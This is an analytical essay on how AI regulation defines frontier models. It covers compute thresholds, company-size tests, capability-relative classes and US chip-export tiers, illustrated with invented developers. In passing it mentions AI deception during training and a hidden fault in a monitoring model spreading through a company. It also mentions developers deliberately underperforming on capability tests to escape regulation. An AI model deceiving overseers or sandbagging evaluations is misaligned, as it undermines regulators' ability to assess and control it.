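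The 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds rest on the general scaling argument and an estimate of how much compute the best models of 2023 had used, not on an experiment that found danger at that scale. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Heim and Koessler defend the numbers as a precaution. In their view, a regulator that chooses 10^25 should believe that systems like GPT-4 deserve oversight, and one that chooses 10^26 should believe that no existing model has worrying capabilities, even after improvements.

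Biden's order set a third threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Heim and Koessler doubt that a compute threshold makes sense for these models, because researchers know much less about scaling in biology and the quality of the data matters more. Specialised tools also need only about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, so many laboratories could cross the threshold. Defenders of compute thresholds do not insist on one where there is no good scaling law.

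### Better algorithms

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, questioned compute as a proxy for risk in a 2024 critique and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. One reason is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with fewer operations. Researchers measure this as "effective compute", the compute a run would have needed with older methods. Under the invented law above, an algorithm ten times as efficient lets a run of 10^25 operations reach a loss of 1.59, which used to take 10^26.

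Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that pace has continued since the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, a training run of 10^24 operations in October 2026 would produce a model as good as a run of 10^25 did at the start. Matching that model would take about 2.6×10^24 operations at the slow end of the range and about 1.3×10^23 at the fast end. These are projections, and the spread between them is large enough to make a fixed threshold look arbitrary.

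Of the invented developers, C could match A's current model in about two years at the central rate, with no more than the 4×10^25 FLOP it uses now, and it would still have no obligations under the state laws.

Heim and Koessler reply that this is ordinary progress, not evasion. A company can't decide to become more efficient to avoid a rule, and officials can change the number as algorithms improve. They admit it is not obvious whether officials should lower the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, or raise it to avoid supervising every startup that can now afford a capable model. Better defences would also be a reason to raise it, because the same capability would then do less harm.

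These goals could lead to thresholds about 250 times apart. If the Commission had revised its 10^25 threshold in October 2026, it would have lowered it to about 10^24 to keep covering what a run of 10^25 could achieve in June 2024. To keep pace with the largest runs, which grow fourfold a year at Heim and Koessler's rate, it would have raised it to about 2.5×10^26. All four invented developers are above the lower threshold, but only A is above the higher one.

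The efficiency objection does not defeat the compute threshold, but it does require a decision about what the threshold is for. The AI Act is ambiguous on this. It defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, which Heim and Koessler take to mean that the threshold should follow the frontier. But it also lists better algorithms as a reason to change the threshold, and these are normally an argument for lowering it. The Act lists more efficient hardware as well, which Heim and Koessler think may be a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips let more people afford a 10^25 FLOP training run but don't make the resulting model more dangerous.

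Regulators could also set the threshold in effective compute, much as economists adjust prices for inflation. They would need an agreed performance test to make the adjustment, and none exists. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this approach for now.

### Reasoning models

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) questions whether large training runs will remain the main source of progress. Scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gain much of their ability from further training with rewards and from the computation they do while answering.

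Caputo cites press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest pre-training runs, though he notes that others dispute this. He also says the supply of text is limited. One estimate puts the world's stock at around 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already seemed to use about 15 trillion. If companies turn to other methods, he expects more of them to reach the frontier, which would make it harder for regulators to rely on watching a few well-known companies.

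Even before reasoning models became common, estimates showed large gains from techniques applied after pre-training. Pistillo and colleagues report that many of these techniques improve a model as much as using five times the training compute would, and some as much as using twenty times, usually for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP could therefore perform like one trained with 10^26 to 4×10^26 FLOP without these techniques.

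The obvious remedy is to count the later training too, as the EU and the states do. Heim and Koessler instead recommended counting only pre-training, because scaling laws describe only that stage, later training used little compute, and developers who adapt a model would otherwise have to keep recalculating. When they wrote, later training typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the highest case they knew of for a large model.

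Training by reward can use far more compute. If a model uses 10^12 operations per token and writes 20,000 tokens on each practice problem, each attempt takes 2×10^16 operations. A billion attempts would then take 2×10^25, twice the EU threshold. On this point, the lawmakers' version now looks better than the advice.

Compute used to answer users' questions is harder to include in a threshold, and none of the four laws counts it. Developers rarely publish figures for it, and users can increase it, for example by asking the same question many times and keeping the best answer. Pistillo and colleagues consider it relevant to capability but probably impractical to use in a threshold.

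A better defense is that a filter only has to put models in roughly the right order. Heim and Koessler argue that improvements after pre-training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations, and that some of them work better on larger models. If A and C apply the same techniques, A's model should still be ahead.

This answer works for a threshold meant to find the leading models. It works less well for one meant to find dangerous models, since C's improved model may now do things that worried people when only A's could do them. For that purpose, Heim and Koessler suggest adding a safety margin by setting the threshold about ten times lower. Lowering the American threshold of 10^26 by that margin gives 10^25, the EU's threshold.

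The ordering could also break down if one company discovered a method that its rivals lacked, or if pre-training stopped mattering much. Heim and Koessler expected any such shift to be gradual. In that case, they recommend combining compute with capability tests and the number of users. But if tests can bring in a model below the compute threshold, somebody has to test the models below it, and one of the main reasons for the compute filter was to spare regulators that work.

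## The case for drawing the line by the size of the company

Compute thresholds classify models, so regulators have to decide how to count the compute used for reasoning, how to treat distilled models and when to change the threshold. Entity-based regulation avoids some of those decisions by classifying companies instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the main case for it in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie Endowment paper that counts five to ten frontier firms in the United States.

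They offer sample wording for a statute that would define a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Covered research means work on general models, which developers train on large and varied data to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. A company that builds only fraud detectors would not count, however much it spent.

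Because the test includes what a company "plans to spend", it covers a new laboratory as soon as the laboratory has a large budget, before it has trained or sold anything. The $1 billion figure is an illustration. Legislators could pick another figure, count only spending on compute, or combine a spending test with a compute threshold.

### Why regulate the firm

Part of the argument is that model thresholds work badly. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at maths and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. They also list questions that any compute rule has to settle. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the compute used to run it count as training compute? If a model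 above the threshold invents a more efficient design, does a small model built on that design count too? States could answer these questions differently, so the same model could be a frontier model in one state but not in another.

The other part of the case would hold even if everyone could measure models perfectly, because a firm can create serious risks that no single model poses by itself. Suppose a developer guards a powerful training method badly and a foreign state steals it. That state can then build a dangerous model, even if all the developer's own models are safe. Or suppose a company has one model that is very capable of acting on its own but has no special knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model trained on sensitive biological data. Someone inside the company could connect the two to make a system more dangerous than either. A developer may also use one model to monitor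 its security or help train the next model, so a hidden fault in the first can spread through the company.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are more like banks than drug companies, because a widely used AI system faces new attacks every week and its safety depends on how the company responds. A bank's products can likewise become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, whereas a drug company's later actions usually don't make a pill it has already shipped more dangerous. American law therefore tends to regulate banks as institutions and drugs one product at a time.

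Regulating the company also makes reporting simpler. Under a model-based rule, a developer files a report when it releases a new model, and someone has to decide whether a fine-tuned or recombined version is new. Under the proposed company-based rule, the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, and in between on any major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

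These examples are persuasive about what the rules should cover, but they do not settle which companies the rules should apply to. A law can use a compute threshold to pick the companies and then regulate their conduct as a whole. California does roughly this, since its framework duty extends to how a company uses its models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept such a hybrid as a sensible intermediate step. Their narrower argument for a spending trigger is that the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do and are easier for legislators without technical training to follow.

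The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) disagreed in its comments on the draft of California's frontier AI report. For now, it preferred compute thresholds combined with other measures. It accepted that such thresholds go out of date, so it wanted definitions that officials can update quickly.

### Revenue, research spending and chips

Tests of company size can conflict with one another as much as compute thresholds do. Of the invented developers, A leads on every measure and passes every test below. B has a very large model and little revenue, C is a big company whose models trail A's, and D is the small firm that distilled A's model. E, which is new, has raised billions of dollars from investors, has trained a model with 2×10^26 operations, and sells nothing.

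| Yearly measure | B | C | D | E | Threshold | Above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from any source | $80 million | $2 billion | $30 million | $0 | $500 million | C |
| Revenue from AI | $80 million | $300 million | $30 million | $0 | $500 million | None |
| Spending on AI research | $500 million | $400 million | $40 million | $3 billion | $1 billion | E |
| AI chips in use | 25,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 | E |

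Revenue is the easiest measure of size to check, because companies already keep audited accounts. The three states use it for their upper tier, though only for developers above 10^26 operations. A revenue threshold alone would cover C, which makes most of its money from other software, and miss E. The real company most like E is probably Safe Superintelligence.

Counting only AI revenue excludes C but creates an accounting problem. If a search engine shows an AI summary above its advertisements, someone has to decide how much of the advertising revenue comes from AI.

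Research spending is closer to what worries Ball and Ramakrishnan, and a line based on it would include E. But it measures effort rather than results. If C tripled its AI budget to $1.2 billion, it would join the class even if its models stayed weak. The definition of spending can also have odd effects. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its threshold, so a developer just below the threshold could move into a higher class by spending more on safety.

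Ball has also drafted a statute with a different test, an average of 25 million monthly users in the United States over the preceding twelve months. This measures how many people a failure would reach, so a laboratory like E, with no product, would score zero.

Any of these tests gives a company a reason to split itself up and keep each part below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts have long dealt with this tactic. Courts can ignore a sham separation between a company and its owner, and banking law counts firms under common control together. An attempt would also be easy to spot because so few companies are near the frontier.

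### How far ahead the largest developers are

A threshold based on company size works best if a few companies are far larger than the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The estimates include capacity used for research, training and serving customers.

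| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The largest developer has less than three times as much as the smallest, and the low end of every interval is above 500,000. A threshold of 500,000 would include all five with some confidence. E's 120,000 chips would be about a fifth of what SpaceXAI used.

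There is clearly a top group, but the estimates do not show how far behind it the sixth company is, because Epoch AI covered only these five. Microsoft and Amazon may also have large in-house efforts whose size Epoch AI could not estimate. The five companies do not hold most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the working total at roughly 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and the median estimates for the five add up to about 38% of that. Much of the rest runs advertising systems, robotics, biology and smaller language models.

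A compute test for companies also needs a rule for whose chips count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use, so a test based on chips owned would miss both and cover the companies that rent to them. Google owned about five million H100 equivalents, but DeepMind used only part of them, and outsiders don't know how much, which is why the estimate for DeepMind has such a wide interval. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting that compute would raise OpenAI's total by around 25%. Regulators would have to make rulings on all of this, much like the ones Ball and Ramakrishnan dislike in training-compute rules.

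The claim that companies change more slowly than models is only partly true. The group of leading companies has been fairly stable, but their size has not. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later, so a threshold of 500,000 would have missed it until 2025. Spending has grown almost as fast. OpenAI expects to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget, and $1 billion is 2% of that. A fixed dollar threshold would still include the leaders, but it would also include more and more companies well behind them.

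### The small firm with a dangerous model

D meets none of the company tests in the table. A law based on company size would not apply to D even if its distilled model could help someone make a biological weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this perhaps the more concerning objection to their proposal.

They reply that if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, rules for the largest firms will be insufficient but still necessary. The most advanced models may bring risks that weaker ones don't, such as sophisticated deception during training, and society will still need to know about those risks first. They say they have no "very good answer" for firms behind the frontier. A second company-based scheme might cover those firms if only a manageable number had the dangerous capability, but they doubt that situation would last. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten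 personal liberty and probably fail without close cooperation between governments. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

Company size is a sensible way to identify who builds the newest capabilities, but it misses many developers who have capabilities that are two years old. Rules for large firms can have a limited effect on other developers, because they can require A to detect and report attempts to copy its model. If D distilled A's model without permission, such a rule might have stopped it, but the rule would not stop a small developer that built the same capability independently.

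### Anthropic's combined test

Anthropic (2026) proposed combining a compute threshold with a company-size threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. The rule would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million a year in AI revenue, adjusted for inflation, or more than $1 billion a year in AI research spending. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and the framework allows for a capability threshold if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

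Of the four firms in the table, only E would be covered. B and C have large enough models but fail both money tests. D fails every test, as it does under Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger. The compute threshold therefore does little to protect small developers here. It mainly excludes rich companies that spend heavily on AI without training large models of their own.

Anthropic's critics see self-interest in its proposals. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", accused the company of a "regulatory capture" strategy, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV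 for AI* (2026). He argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow.

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill, and Sacks posted a response the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of it. Sacks asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but thought that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

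He would have a strong case if compute were the only test, because many start-ups can raise the $7 million or so that Heim and Koessler estimate such a run costs in chip rental. But the research test requires more than 140 times as much spending every year, and the revenue test excludes almost any company that people would ordinarily call a start-up. The company test in the June framework therefore answers most of the objection.

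It is less certain whether the draft bill kept that test. Baker Botts, writing in November 2026, attributes it to the framework and does not say that the bill repeats it. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represents the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the draft a translation of the framework into legislative language. His reply to critics, which thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, takes up four complaints, none of them about which companies the bill would cover. Most likely the company test survived and Sacks left it out, but the public accounts don't prove it.

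He is still partly right about "eventually", because inflation adjustment won't keep pace with this industry. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. More young companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue, and those that train large models will join the class. That is a fault only if a company of that size still deserves a start-up's exemption.

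*When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* accepts that Anthropic's line spares small laboratories, but describes what lies above it as a "permissioned frontier", where a newcomer needs the kind of safety apparatus that the incumbents already have. No threshold can answer this version of the complaint, because it is an objection to having demanding duties at the frontier at all, and moving the line would only change when a growing company becomes subject to them.

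### Whom the other federal bills cover

In 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would apply to the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* mentions no test of company size. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it.

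The Great American AI Act, a House draft from June 2026, mostly follows the state definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft differs in one important way, by setting a revenue threshold even for ordinary frontier developers. A laboratory with no revenue, like E, would presumably fall outside both tiers.

The FRONTIER Act supplies the legislative text for one part of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). It has three tiers. The lowest consists of frontier developers, defined much as in the three states (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The upper tiers depend on both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including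 those of affiliates (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

The table applies the proposals to the same four firms, assuming that their yearly figures have held steady for three years.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | Company test | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | None | More than $1 billion a year on AI research, spent or planned | E |
| Anthropic | 10^25 | More than $500 million a year in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research | E |
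| Hawley and Blumenthal | 10^26 | None reported | B, E |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10^26 | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | B |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10^26 | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | None of the four |

Anthropic's proposal covers E but not B, while the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers do the reverse. The Act's $1 billion spending threshold applies to a three-year total, so B meets it by spending $500 million a year. E spends six times as much but has no revenue, and the Act requires both spending and revenue. E would count as a large developer once it had earned more than $50 million, which one successful product could bring in within months. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports.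 If the bill kept the framework's tests, though, each would cover some companies that the other doesn't.

The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its thresholds, but not lower them. It would instruct a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the thresholds at least every two years so that they cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others. If a review found that C or D had become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it, because the Under Secretary could not lower the compute threshold.

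## The case for a class that moves with the most capable models

A threshold in dollars or FLOP goes out of date unless someone revises it, so some researchers and policy groups prefer to define "frontier" by how capable a model is compared with the best current models. A model would count as frontier if it performed nearly as well as the best models, however little money or compute its training took, and would stop counting once the best models were far enough ahead.

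In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for a class that moves with the most capable models, as part of a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies. They prefer to define the class by capability because it bears more directly on risk than computing power or research budgets do. They add that people understand the most capable systems least because those systems are new, so scrutinizing them is most useful. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who proposed the spending threshold, are co-authors, though not every author endorses every claim.

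### How close to the best is close enough

A usable definition of frontier models has to state how far behind the leader a model can be. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank, describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act describes high-impact capabilities in much the same way. Read strictly, this wording covers only the leading models. Yet the article also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as developers of frontier models, even though it gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a clear lead.

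The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, urges Congress to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, define frontier AI. CAISI would consult industry, base the definition on the capabilities that make models risky, and update it regularly. The paper warns that too broad a class would make developers of fairly harmless models pay for audits and reports they don't need, while too narrow a class would leave out risky models. It also objects that models with identical abilities can face different rules, because a developer can shrink a large model by pruning (deleting parameters that contribute little) or quantization (storing parameters less precisely) and keep much of what it could do.

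The think tank wants the class to stay small and to be defined by dangerous capabilities. Both are possible while only a few companies have those capabilities, but the proposal does not resolve the conflict that arises when more do. Once many developers can build a model that is good at cyberattacks, CAISI would have to either let the class grow or raise the standard above a level it had previously called dangerous.

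The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) from a programme co-led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge. The report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed number of parameters or operations. Its class includes the best systems in specialised fields, so it would cover a leading drug-discovery system of the kind that Anderljung and colleagues left out. The boundary also depends on the tools and permissions people give a model. The same model might count as frontier AI when it can run commands on a hospital's servers but not when it only answers questions in a chat window. This definition works for a survey of risks like this report, but in a statute it would leave companies unsure whether their models were covered.

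Brundage and colleagues offer the most exact version. They count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it matches or beats the best system of a year earlier across a wide range of general tests. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly call a model frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on either ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities.

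### A one-year lag applied to five developers

To apply the rule on a given date, a regulator finds the best score any model had reached a year earlier. Any model that now scores at least that high is in the class. The table shows invented scores on a composite benchmark for the five invented developers. Each figure is the score of the developer's best model on that date.

| | July 2024 | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
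|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 48 | 56 | 64 | 72 |
| B | 36 | 44 | 52 | 60 | 66 |
| C | 35 | 38 | 41 | 44 | 47 |
| D | – | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| E | – | – | – | – | 60 |
| Score needed | | | 40 | 48 | 56 |
| In the class | | | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B, E |

C leaves the class in January 2026 even though its models keep getting better, because A improves faster. D enters on the same date with its distilled model, which none of the three state laws covers, and leaves six months later without having changed anything. E enters in July 2026 with no product and no revenue, the result Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted from their spending test.

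The length of the lag greatly affects which models qualify. With a lag of six months, a model would need 64 points in July 2026, and only A and B would qualify. With a lag of two years, it would need 40, and all five would qualify. Brundage and colleagues use 12 months for discussion, without deriving it, and acknowledge that any single threshold has problems.

They also warn that the size of the class depends on the speed of progress. In January 2026, D is 14 points behind A and still in the class. But if A and B had both stopped improving in July 2025, B would be outside the class a year later, though only four points behind A. So the class shrinks when progress slows and grows when it speeds up, regardless of any change in how dangerous the models are.

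The two versions of the rule can also give different results for the same model. Suppose A and B had both used their July 2025 models only internally until October 2025. In July 2026, neither model would have been widely deployed for 12 months. Under the Frontier Model Forum's rule, D would only have to beat A's 48-point model, and it would stay in the class.

### Planning for a score nobody has yet

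A developer learns a model's score only after training, which is too late to trigger any duty that must begin during the run. Companies also use models internally before they release them. ARI, a US advocacy group, argues in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that such models can reach dangerous capabilities before the public has access to them.

The lag makes this problem less serious because the required score is fixed a year in advance. A reached 72 in July 2026, so a model will need to score 72 in July 2027. C can compare that score with a forecast for its next model, since scaling laws predict general performance fairly well and a composite benchmark measures it. If C expects to score 55, it doesn't need to prepare for being in the class, but if it expects 71, it has to prepare for both outcomes. C loses this advance notice if the leader's best model is secret, which is a good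 reason to follow the Frontier Model Forum and count only deployed models when setting the required score.

An agency that rewrites a definition whenever it sees fit gives no such notice. Under the Center for Data Innovation's proposal, a developer's ability to plan would depend on how often CAISI revised the definition and how long it waited before applying the new one.

Brundage and colleagues concede that proxies such as compute are more predictable for companies. ARI proposes starting with such proxies. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and, with CAISI's help, adopt a capability-based definition "in time". This is probably the most realistic route to a moving class, though it postpones the difficult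 task of writing that definition.

### When the tests stop working

Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. If several models score 97 or 98 out of 100, a one-point difference may be only luck, and a rule that depends on it is arbitrary. Companies can also dispute test conditions. A reasoning model's score depends on how long its developer lets it compute, so one model can have several scores, and a company that wants to stay out of the class has a motive to report the lowest.

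A relative rule handles outdated benchmarks better than a fixed score would, because officials never need to decide what 56 points means in absolute terms. If they replace the benchmark, they can compare last year's best model with this year's candidates on the new one, provided last year's model is still available. A broad suite of tests also makes it harder for a developer to hide a model's ability, since the model would have to underperform on most of them.

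Neither remedy helps with narrow systems. Brundage and colleagues accept that a model trained on unusual data might be dangerous in one area and still score poorly on general benchmarks. They suggest one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough to qualify.

Running these tests takes staff. Brundage and colleagues write that the UK's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and that CAISI has substantially fewer resources. CAISI would need to be much larger than they describe for officials to check a capability threshold themselves.

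### Dangerous models that leave the class

Under a one-year lag, a model leaves the class a year after another model first beats it. D's model could do the same things in July 2026 as in January, so if it could help someone attack a power grid in January, it still could in July, when the rule no longer applied to it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because copies stay in circulation whatever happens to the developer. Brundage and colleagues designed their audits for closed models, so their proposal doesn't directly face the open-weight problem.

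The best reply is that the class exists to find out about new dangers early. Auditors who have examined A's model know what to look for in D's, which Brundage and colleagues count among the benefits of auditing the leaders. By the time models have had an ability for a year, software companies may have fixed the flaws that the first such models found. Anderljung and colleagues similarly accepted in 2023 that models could leave the frontier class as society's defences improved.

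But they made a model's exit depend on the state of those defences, whereas a lag makes it depend on how much time has passed. Defenders might need three months to patch a web browser but ten years to replace the control systems of a water utility. The reply therefore works for duties meant for learning, such as audits, tests and incident reports. It is much weaker for security rules and limits on release, which should last as long as the danger does. A legislator who also wants those needs a second test that does not move with the leading models, such as a fixed level of skill at cyberattacks.

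### Leaving the decision to an official

The United States already has a class with no published numerical threshold. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for testing the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, determines when a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, and if it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

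The test measures a dangerous ability directly, and officials can change the test without new legislation. Developers cannot train a model to do badly on questions they have never seen. Unlike a lag rule, the test does not remove a model from the class just because a better one appears. It is narrow, though, because a model that could help design a pathogen would not qualify if it was poor at hacking.

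Outsiders can't tell which of the five invented developers it would cover. The framework that sets out the details was due within 60 days, and the White House finished it in August. As of 13 October 2026, the government had not published it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The best public account is *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), which cites three unnamed people who said the framework covers top-tier products from US developers and exempts open-weight models. If that is right, D could stay outside by publishing its weights, however good its model was at hacking. Yet a senior NSA official said later that month that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top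 official says*.

Critics mostly accept that officials should keep the tests themselves secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, grants that secrecy stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, but objects that smaller companies and researchers cannot learn what the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges each model against it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already hold contracts with the Defense Department and take no money from AI developers. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision.

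Critics gained further examples in June. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress calls the result a de facto licensing system, though it says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein described the export letter to Anthropic as "standardless". Both cases came before the framework was finished, and the export controls rest on a different legal power, so they are evidence of how officials use discretion over frontier models, not of how the NSA director applies the new class.

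Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* partly defends the secrecy. The column argues that nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so there is little method to hide, and that the arrangement mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. That is a fair reason to keep findings secret, but not to hide which models the government wants to see. Companies that officials have not briefed still have to decide whether to take part, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the August briefing.

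De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, models her proposal on export controls. For decades the government has published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds that bring a product under those controls while keeping its own assessment methods classified. For AI, she proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, which officials would revise over time, and secret tests for the models it selects. A developer could then predict before the end of a training run whether to expect a review. A compute threshold would still need regular revision, but a wrong one would do less harm because the tests would decide which models count as covered.

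## How countries are sorted by AI capability and readiness

Governments and researchers also sort whole countries, for different reasons. US officials have sorted them to decide who may buy advanced AI chips. Legal scholars have separated the few states whose companies build leading models from the many whose companies only use them. The World Internet Conference has graded 24 countries on how prepared they are for frontier AI risks. These schemes measure different things, so a country can do well in one and badly in another.

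### Tiers for buying chips

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US rule, sorted every country into one of three groups. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, published it in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The bureau feared that rivals, above all China, would steal the weights of the best models or buy enough chips through third countries to train their own. It also accepted that American companies needed data centres abroad and that other countries could benefit from AI. So it required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, and made that licence easy or hard to get depending on the destination.

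The rule counted chips in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. Twelve million TPP is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The table uses that rate. Its group names are unofficial descriptions.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
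| Favoured | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the UK | Usually no licence, if the buyer certifies that it will follow rules on use and resale |
| Capped | Every country outside the other two groups | About 49,000 H100s per country in total for 2025–2027; no licence for small orders, up to about 1,700 a year per buyer |
| Embargoed | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Officials presume that they will refuse a licence |

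In *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the countries it favoured. The criteria were that a country's government had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and that conditions there would encourage firms to use AI in ways that served the security interests of the United States and its allies. Neither criterion measures a country's AI capability. The list includes ten of the EU's 27 members but not Poland, Austria or Portugal, although all 27 share a single market.

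Every country in the middle group had the same cap, so Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, could buy as many chips as India, with more than 1.4 billion. That is about one chip for every eight Icelanders and one for every 30,000 Indians. Each country's cap was roughly a twelfth of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips held at the end of 2025 by SpaceXAI, the smallest of its five leading developers.

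There were two ways around the cap, so in practice a country's group set a default for buyers the bureau had not vetted. If a government promised to protect the chips, the bureau could raise its allowance by up to 100%, though no country was listed for this in January 2025. A company that met security conditions could also apply for approval as a "validated end user". By 2027 an approved company could have held about 316,000 H100s in a single capped country, more than six times the national cap, and those chips would not have counted towards it. The bureau chose these limits to keep such companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

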